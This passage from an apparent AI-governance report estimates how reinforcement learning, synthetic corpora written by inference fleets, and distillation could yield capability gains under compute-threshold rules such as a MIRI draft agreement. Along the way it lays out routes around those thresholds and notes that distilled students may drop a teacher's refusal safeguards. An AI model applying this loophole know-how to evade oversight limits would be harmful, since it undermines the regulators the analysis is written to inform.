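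With that B, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about five times as much compute. A further tenfold increase brings the model to 99.5%, after which more compute adds almost nothing. Changes to the method can raise the ceiling. In one set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also helped. Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

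Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads a much slower return from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On AIME, 100 times as much inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A second chart, which covers both models, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. (OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the range.)

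If scores could run from 0 to 100%, Ord's trend would correspond to a B of about 0.3, compared with 1.70 for Khatri and colleagues. Part of the gap between five and 10,000 comes from what each analysis measured. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, left the first 1,500 chip-hours out of their fit, and measured progress towards a ceiling of 64.5%. Ord's second chart covers two generations of models, and OpenAI could change its methods and tasks between them. His long, gentle slope may therefore consist of several short, steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. If so, both findings would be right, because a given set-up would improve quickly and then stop, and a developer would have to keep finding better set-ups to go further. Nobody can check this without OpenAI's data.

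Their practical conclusions differ more. Khatri and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is becoming predictable enough to plan large runs, much as pre-training already is. Ord thinks the cheap gains are nearly over. He argues that reinforcement learning began at about 1% of a model's training cost, so developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord also estimates that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He calls this an educated guess, based on his reading of the OpenAI charts and two separate estimates of how inference trades off against training.

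Prime Intellect's two models illustrate how much the starting point matters. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and its scores rose only from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024 and from 64.8% to 64.9% on AIME 2025. INTELLECT-3 started from a base model, and its scores were still rising when the run ended. Similarly, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that the early part of training produces a disproportionate share of the gains.

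The huge ratios in Ord's argument can also make reinforcement learning seem to have used more compute than it has. By its last update, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had received at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as after its first, but Khatri and colleagues put the whole run at only 3.75% of pre-training compute. For a rule with a limit in FLOP, the absolute amount of compute matters more than the ratio.

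### What an inference-only rule stops and what it leaves

A rule that forbids every update allows only the first half of the loop. The operator can still generate and score as many answers as it likes and pick out the best ones for its users, which is the amplification described in the previous section, but the model doesn't get any better at producing them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains came from 650 turns of the loop, each starting with answers from a newer version of the model.

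Saving the scored answers for later would not fully make up for this, because they go out of date as the model changes. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no harm from training on answers up to four steps old, and Senghaas and colleagues discarded any answer written by more than eight successive versions of the model. If updates became legal again, a large store of answers from one frozen model would support only a short stretch of reinforcement learning before the operator needed fresh ones. The correct answers would remain more useful as examples for a model to imitate, which is a separate route.

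The rollouts look much like ordinary use, partly because developers generate them with the same software they use to serve customers, as Gholipour and colleagues point out. Different chips can generate the rollouts and compute the updates, so a machine can do a large part of a reinforcement-learning run without doing any training. Rollouts differ from ordinary use in some ways, such as frequent parameter changes and the need to record each token's probability, but an inspector would have to look beyond the arithmetic to find these differences.

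A rule that caps updates instead of banning them leaves much more room for reinforcement learning. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. If only updates count, the operator can train on about 170 billion tokens. If it keeps one rollout in ten, it can generate 1.7 trillion tokens to choose from, which uses another 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would be more than four times the limit, and the uncounted part grows as the tasks get harder. Anyone who drafts such a rule therefore faces an important choice about whether rollouts should count towards the threshold.

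Even if rollouts counted toward the MIRI draft's post-training limit, the limit might not have stopped DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3.75% of that is about 1.1 × 10²³. But the 3.75% is a ratio of chip-hours, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably took less than 10²³ FLOP. A run that raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% would therefore probably have stayed under the limit with every rollout included. The draft would have required inspectors to approve the run in advance, so whether it went ahead would have depended on their decision rather than on the limit.

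## How fast could an inference fleet write a training corpus?

Scored answers go out of date as the model that wrote them changes, but ordinary text doesn't. A model can learn from an essay or a worked example whoever wrote it, and developers already put a great deal of synthetic text into pre-training. Under an inference-only rule, an operator could have its chips write such text for months and keep it for a later training run. The time this takes depends on the amount of text, the number of chips and the speed at which each chip writes:

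days = tokens / (chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day.

### A corpus for the largest run under the MIRI limit

Suppose the operator wants to train a student model with 20 billion active parameters, using the full 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the run reaches the limit after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so writing the whole corpus takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If 10,000 chips each write 500 tokens per second, they produce 432 billion tokens a day and finish in about 19 days.

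Writing the corpus takes more computing than training on it when the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. Here the teacher has five times as many, so the operator does 1.7 times as much computing before the training run as during it. The MIRI draft's thresholds don't cover any of the computing done before the run.

A smaller student needs more text to reach the same limit. With 10 billion active parameters, it would need 16.7 trillion tokens, and the fleet would need 39 days to write them. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that developers' models are shrinking by about 40% a year, relative to the size that would get the most out of their training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

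The table varies the other terms for the original student.

| Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Share of text discarded | Days to obtain 8.3 trillion usable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | None | 19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | None | 193 |
| 100,000 | 500 | None | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 226 | None | 43 |
| 10,000 | 316 | None | 31 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | None | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 500 | Half | 39 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 193 |
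| 16 | 500 | None | About 12,000 (33 years) |

The last row shows the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, so a small private cluster could not write the corpus with a teacher of this size.

The speeds other than 500 come from published figures. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of several synthetic datasets. For one of them, REWIRE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 H100-hours, or about 316 tokens per second per chip. Wccftech's *Here's How NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Is Dominating Long Context DeepSeek Workloads* gives a peak of 226 tokens per second per chip for a DeepSeek model working with very long texts on Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips. On the same type of chip, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra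 Platform* reports "millions of tokens per second" for DeepSeek-R1 across 288 chips, which would be about 7,000 per chip even if the total were only two million.

The two DeepSeek results differ by a factor of about 30, probably in large part because a chip can work on fewer texts at once when it has to hold very long ones in memory. An operator writing a corpus can keep the texts short and, with no users waiting for quick replies, set up its chips for volume. With recent chips, 500 tokens per second looks like a cautious assumption.

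The corpus would also be cheap by the standards of the industry. Writing it at 500 tokens per second would take about 4.6 million chip-hours. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, puts the cost of two recent Nvidia chips at $2.21 and $2.65 an hour, so the corpus would cost $10 million to $12 million.

### Existing corpora and Google's monthly token count

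One company has already produced a synthetic corpus of this size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) describes an open model with 13 billion active parameters that Arcee AI trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow. DatologyAI, a data curation company, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. The training tokens came from a pool of 20 trillion, so roughly 40% of the pool would be synthetic if it included all of this text.

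Other synthetic datasets are smaller. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia rephrased about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens.

Large providers process far more text than this for their users. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that its models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. At that rate, Google processes 8.3 trillion tokens in less than two hours. But the count includes both the tokens that models read and those they write, and only written tokens could go into a new corpus.

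Pichai did not say how the total divides, and the division varies a lot with the task. SemiAnalysis tests one DeepSeek model with 8,192 tokens of input for every 1,024 of output, so the model writes one token in nine. In *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the firm uses equal amounts of each. Applying a few possible shares to Google's total gives:

| Share of Google's tokens that models write | Written tokens per month | Time to write 8.3 trillion |
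|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1,600 trillion | 4 hours |
| One in nine | 356 trillion | 17 hours |
| One in a hundred | 32 trillion | 8 days |

Even at the lowest of these shares, Google would be writing text faster than the fleet in the worked case. It might not be able to write a corpus with a large teacher at this speed, because the total covers models of many sizes and a small model needs much less computing per token. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, written about an earlier count, objects that such totals mostly measure computing effort rather than real use. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of popularity, but computing effort matters more for an inference-only rule because an operator could redirect it.

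Google's internal use is perhaps a more informative comparison. Pichai said the company's own AI developer tools were processing over three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. If models write one in nine of those tokens, the tools would take 25 days to produce as much text as the worked case. A cap on tokens would have to distinguish a training corpus from a large company's ordinary programming work.

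### Do models learn more from synthetic text than from web pages?

Developers make synthetic text for pre-training in two main ways. One is to ask a model to write new material, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic, from what it learned in training. The other is to give the model a web page and ask for a clearer version, a summary or a set of questions and answers.

Microsoft's Phi models made generated textbooks well known as training data. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) recounts that Phi models with under 2 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text, outperformed models up to ten times their size. But finished models differ in many ways besides their data, so comparing them can't show how much the textbooks contributed. Controlled experiments give better evidence, because they train the same model on the same number of tokens and change only the text.

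Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of these experiments at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks or mixtures of these. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic text. The team then measured each trained model's loss on ordinary text from many fields.

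Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks became better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

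DatologyAI compared its own rephrased data with earlier datasets. It replaced 40% of RedPajama, a minimally filtered web corpus, with synthetic text from each dataset in turn, and trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

| Synthetic 40% of the training text | How its makers produced it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (all RedPajama) | Web pages | 56.6% |
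| WRAP | Rephrased as questions and answers | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | Generated textbooks, blog posts and stories | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-CC, best synthetic part | Rephrased in several styles from selected pages | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | Rephrased in many styles from selected pages | 63.7% |

The model trained on BeyondWeb matched the all-RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, which is 7.7 times faster. It matched the Nemotron-CC model 2.7 times faster. Rephrasing explains only part of the 7.7-fold speed-up, because DatologyAI, which sells this kind of data, rephrased carefully selected pages and compared the result with a corpus that had little selection.

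A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* separates the two effects better. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5% after training on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice, for 20 billion tokens in total. It scored 49.2% when a rephrased version of the same pages replaced the second copy. The rephrased copy added no new pages, so the 3.7-point gain came from the rewriting and from whatever the rewriting model added of its own.

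The 2026 experiments by Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used a stronger baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased text and half well-filtered web text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the best existing web corpus scored 13.8 out of 100, as such small models do badly on these tests. Training on text rewritten as tutorials, question lists, tables or mathematics problems raised the score to between 14.3 and 15.3, and the best version of their final dataset raised it to 17.2.

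Part of that gain probably comes from the new text resembling the tests. Turning pages into tables with questions raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, but lowered the score on a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking text that happens to match a benchmark's format for better data.

This difference in what they measured may also explain why the two large studies disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text and found that about 30% rephrased text was best. Niklaus and colleagues used mostly question-and-answer tests and found the highest scores at 60% to 80%. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, which suggests that the lower share is the safer guide for the student in the worked case.

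If one-third of the corpus were synthetic, the student would need only 2.8 trillion synthetic tokens, which the fleet would write in less than a week. The other 5.6 trillion tokens would have to come from people.

### The supply of good source text

A 100-billion-parameter teacher also seems far larger than rephrasing requires. Kang and colleagues found that generators above about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. *BeyondWeb* reports diminishing returns beyond 3 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion for most kinds of rewriting. With the mathematics format, for example, a 1-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 15.3, and a 27-billion-parameter generator gave 14.8. The result held for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters. A more demanding format, which asks the generator to plan before it rewrites, did benefit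 from a 4-billion-parameter generator.

The arithmetic of the worked case looks very favorable with small generators. Niklaus and colleagues wrote FinePhrase with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that produced about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would write 8.3 trillion tokens in about 25 hours, and 1,000 would take less than 11 days, so writing speed would hardly limit an operator that only wanted to rephrase existing text.

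The fleet would be more likely to run short of pages worth rephrasing. The quality of the source pages matters less when their rewrites are mixed with an equal amount of high-quality text. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model entirely on high-quality web text and another on equal parts of high-quality text and rewritten low-quality pages, and the second scored higher, 13.0 against 11.8. So an operator can make some use of pages it would otherwise throw away. But a rewritten page can contain only information from the original page and from the generator's training.

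In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how far repeated rewriting can stretch a fixed supply of text. They gave a model with 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of web text, and had a larger model rephrase each document up to 32 times. The smaller model's loss on new web text fell with each increase in the number of versions, but the gains had nearly stopped by 32. With 32 versions, it did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text.

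The average rephrased document had 708 tokens, so 32 versions of 164,000 documents come to about 3.7 billion tokens. They had the same effect as about 96 million extra tokens of web text, so it took roughly 39 synthetic tokens to match one real token.

The rewriting method mattered. When Kim and colleagues split each document into parts and had the larger model insert an explanation between them, the result was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much real text, and the gains showed less sign of stopping. They worked at a very small scale, and the larger model had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may come from its earlier training. They argue from further tests that this does not account for all of the improvement.

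The experiments on generator size also concern rephrasing, which requires a model to write clearly but not to know much. They don't show that a small generator would do as well at producing hard proofs or difficult programs. A strong teacher may still be worth the compute for those tasks, because the student can learn from the teacher's reasoning as well as from the facts in the text.

### Model collapse

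Training on model-written text can lead to what researchers call model collapse. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts and unusual ways of writing can disappear, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every million human-written documents, and a teacher has learned this frequency perfectly. If the teacher writes a million documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. In that case, a student that learns only from those documents never sees the fact and can't pass it on. Over enough generations, more and more rare material disappears this way, and nothing restores it.

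Mixing in human text breaks this chain. If half of every new corpus consists of the original documents, the fact keeps at least half its original frequency, whatever the teacher leaves out. Filtering can remove wrong answers and near-copies before they reach the student, but it can't add what the teacher never wrote.

Filtering can also remove the text that is more useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen's had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. A filter for complete solutions would have favored Qwen's outputs, but student models learned more from SmolLM2's, apparently because they were more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen began with the same word.

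The experimental evidence on model collapse is mixed. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text at the scales they expect developers to use, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. This fits the calculation above, since a rephrased page keeps much of the original's variety, while the variety in a textbook written from a list of topics comes only from the teacher model.

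Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewritten text alone as well as on equal mixtures with web text, and the mixture won for all four formats:

| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Question lists | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

They link the lower scores to the risk of collapse. The scores could also have a simpler cause, which is that a model trained only on tutorials has seen little of any other kind of writing. Both studies cover a single round of training on synthetic text, so neither can show what happens after many rounds.

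An inference-only rule makes the many-generation version of the problem less likely, because each generation needs a new training run and a strict rule allows none. An operator that stored text for a later run would have one frozen teacher and then one student, which is close to the situation these experiments cover. If the rule allowed repeated small runs, the operator could still protect itself by keeping its archive of human text and using it in every run.

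### From a stored corpus to a better model

A stored corpus adds nothing until someone trains a model on it, so a complete ban on training would block all of these gains while it lasted. Under a cap on training compute, the gain would depend on how much the corpus improved a permitted run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists synthetic data among the techniques that have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. If the 2.7-fold speed-up that DatologyAI reports over Nemotron-CC held at the MIRI limit, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Nemotron-CC, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.

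There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain. First, the largest of these controlled experiments used about 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the limit, and Kang and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as models grow. Second, leading developers have used rephrased text for some time. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using it or gaining from it, so the models a new student would have to beat already have part of the improvement.

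The corpus would matter most if an agreement ended suddenly. Writing 500 tokens per second with the teacher in the worked case takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, only about a tenth of the H100 speed implied by the MIRI draft's figures. Training uses much more of a chip's capacity. If it reached 40% of the H100 speed, the 10,000 chips that took 19 days to write the corpus could train the student on it in about three days.

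## What can distillation carry into a smaller or a newer model?

A student model that has finished pre-training can learn much of its teacher's skill in mathematics and programming from the teacher's worked answers. Developers usually give it between a thousand and a few million of these answers. The best-known published examples of this training used less than 10²² FLOP, and runs that small need no report under the MIRI draft.

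### Probabilities, answers and reasoning traces

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). It trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary training, the loss for one token is −log q(t), where t is the token that came next in the text and q(t) is the probability that the model gave it. In distillation the loss becomes:

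−Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the teacher's probability for v. If a text reads "she poured the tea", ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "tea" after "she poured the". A teacher might give 40% to "tea", 30% to "coffee" and almost nothing to "gravel", and distillation teaches the student all of these probabilities from the same text.

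A teacher's probabilities can help a student recognise a class that is missing from its training examples. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, and removed every 3 from the images they gave the student. After the researchers adjusted its tendency to answer "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. For each image of another digit, the teacher's probabilities had shown the student how much that image resembled a 3.

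Google's Gemma team tested the method on language models in *Gemma 2* (2024). It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once to match a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three tests was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. By the usual rules of thumb, training the student took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and running the teacher over the same text took another 7 × 10²¹, so more than half of this compute was inference.

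A company can read these probabilities from its own models, but users of a public service mostly see only text. They can still train a student on the teacher's answers with the ordinary next-token loss, and on its reasoning traces if the service shows them. The final answer to a competition problem may be a three-digit number, which teaches a student very little about the next problem. The reasoning trace may be thousands of tokens long, including false starts and checks, and each step is small enough for a weaker model to imitate.

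*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability by up to about ten times. That looks high for distillation alone. In the one direct comparison the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. The larger figure is based partly on student models up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and these aren't necessarily as good as their teachers.

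### What 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 taught other models

DeepSeek published the most thorough test of training on reasoning traces, in its paper on R1. It had the model answer questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and kept about 600,000 answers that it judged correct. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The combined set of about 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek then trained six open models from other companies on the whole set two or three times, with no reinforcement learning.

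The last column below assumes three passes and 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The first row is the teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | FLOP for the distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | – |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
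| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

Training even the largest student took only about half of 10²² FLOP. With three passes over the same examples, a developer could train a student of almost 130 billion active parameters before reaching the 10²² threshold, and one of about 1.3 trillion before reaching 10²³, where the draft bans post-training.

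The students are smaller than their teacher, R1, mainly in that they use less memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student does more.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at length with reinforcement learning and no teacher. It reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% after distillation. A small model evidently struggles to find by trial and error what it can learn quite easily from a stronger model's worked solutions.

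Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how few examples would do. For *s1* they collected 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They took reasoning traces for these from one of Google's Gemini models and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when software made the model go on reasoning after it tried to stop. A thousand questions picked at random gave 36.7%, and all 59,000 gave 53.3%. (AIME has 30 problems, so the last figure is one problem better than the chosen thousand.)

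Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. That is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a four-hundredth of the reporting threshold. Muennighoff and colleagues think so few examples were enough because the Qwen model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the traces mostly taught it to reason at length with that knowledge. If they are right, the same training should also work on other strong models that haven't yet learned to reason at length, but would do little for one that has.

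The best teacher isn't always the strongest model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared teachers and found that QwQ-32B produced better students than R1, even though QwQ-32B is much smaller and scores lower. They used 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

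### What students don't learn

In DeepSeek's table, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student came closer to its teacher, R1, in math than in science. It scored within five points of R1 on MATH-500. GPQA Diamond depends more on scientific knowledge, and its questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above that level and the student 24.1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's margin over guessing was less than a fifth of R1's. A trace shows how to use a fact in one problem, but a small model can store fewer facts, and the 800,000 training examples mention only some of them.

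A model's size may set a harder limit. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. Common tasks take up the model's limited capacity and leave too little for the rare ones.

A student model can also copy its teacher's style without its competence. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested open models of up to 13 billion parameters that had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More specific tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training examples didn't cover well, and that they had picked up its confident style more than its accuracy. The study predates reasoning traces, which contain much more of the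 teacher's method, but it is still a good reason to distrust a distilled model's score on tests that resemble its training examples.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. This is plausible, since someone who collects the teacher's solutions to train a student has no reason to include its refusals, but Anthropic presents no test of it.

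### The volumes alleged in 2026

A developer can distill a model it doesn't own. Under an inference-only rule, the strongest models would still answer questions from the public, and other developers could train on the answers in whatever small runs the rule allowed. It is hard to tell from outside how much output they would need, but the accusations that American companies made in 2026 give some idea of how much developers may now be collecting.

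In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting, without permission, over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. In June, Anthropic alleged in a letter to two senators that Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In a September report, Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

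Anthropic counts exchanges, which could be short replies or long solutions. The table assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange, close to DeepSeek's average, and a student model with 100 billion active parameters that trains once on every exchange.

| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 5,000 each | FLOP to train on them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
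| Moonshot (February) | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 1.0 × 10²² |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | 65 billion | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Moonshot (September) | 23 million | 115 billion | 6.9 × 10²² |
| Alibaba (June) | 28.8 million | 144 billion | 8.6 × 10²² |

On these assumptions, all the alleged collections would fit under the MIRI draft's 10²³ limit on post-training, but all except DeepSeek's would reach the 10²² threshold and need approval. The volumes are small for a big provider, since the 10,000-chip fleet in the corpus example would generate the largest in about eight hours.

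The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the claims. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* says Alibaba denied wrongdoing, but Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, say it had not replied to the Global Times. Chen and Zhang also quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said such claims have "no factual or legal basis".

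Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the underlying records. Anthropic says it identified each company in February with high confidence, but it sells a competing product and uses the cases to argue for stricter export controls on chips. It also agrees with Tian that distillation is a normal method, which it uses on its own models.

The most capable model in the dispute is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (The Insider) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, though it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled a Fable model to make it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude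 in a significant share of its answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said the claim lacked evidence, and that some of them credited K3's technical innovations. A model can pick up the name from Claude's answers on the open web, so Greenblatt's result is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign. Even if K3 did learn from Claude, much of the capability of a model that size must come from its own pre-training.

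So the volumes show how much output developers may want, but not how much a student needs. The published experiments are a better guide for mathematics, where a thousand traces can double a score and 800,000 can bring a model fairly close to its teacher. The alleged campaigns concentrated on programming and on agents that use tools, which may well need more examples because a single task can take many exchanges. Some of the output also had other uses. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers use such models to write tens of thousands of new tasks.

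Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. An agreement that stopped new models would leave no newer teacher to move to. Weaker developers could catch up with the best existing model but would have trouble passing it by imitation alone. To get further, developers would need a better teacher, and extra run-time compute can supply one.

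### Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

If a model gives better answers with more run-time compute, a developer can train it on those answers. After training, it gives answers of nearly that quality with little compute. The developer can then give the improved model more run-time compute and repeat the process. This loop is usually called iterated distillation and amplification.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed a method called Expert Iteration for the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves, and a tree search, the expert, uses those suggestions to guide its search. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices, and its better suggestions then make the search stronger. Starting from random play, their program eventually beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier computer champion.

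DeepMind used the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* goes through it as a model for what might happen with language models. The network and the search divide the work as they do in AlphaZero. In each round:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. For every move, the search calls the network thousands of times, which amplifies it.
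2. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards those that the search arrived at, and its estimates of the winner towards the actual results.
3. The new network guides the search in the next round.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or more than a thousand rounds of 25,000 games each.

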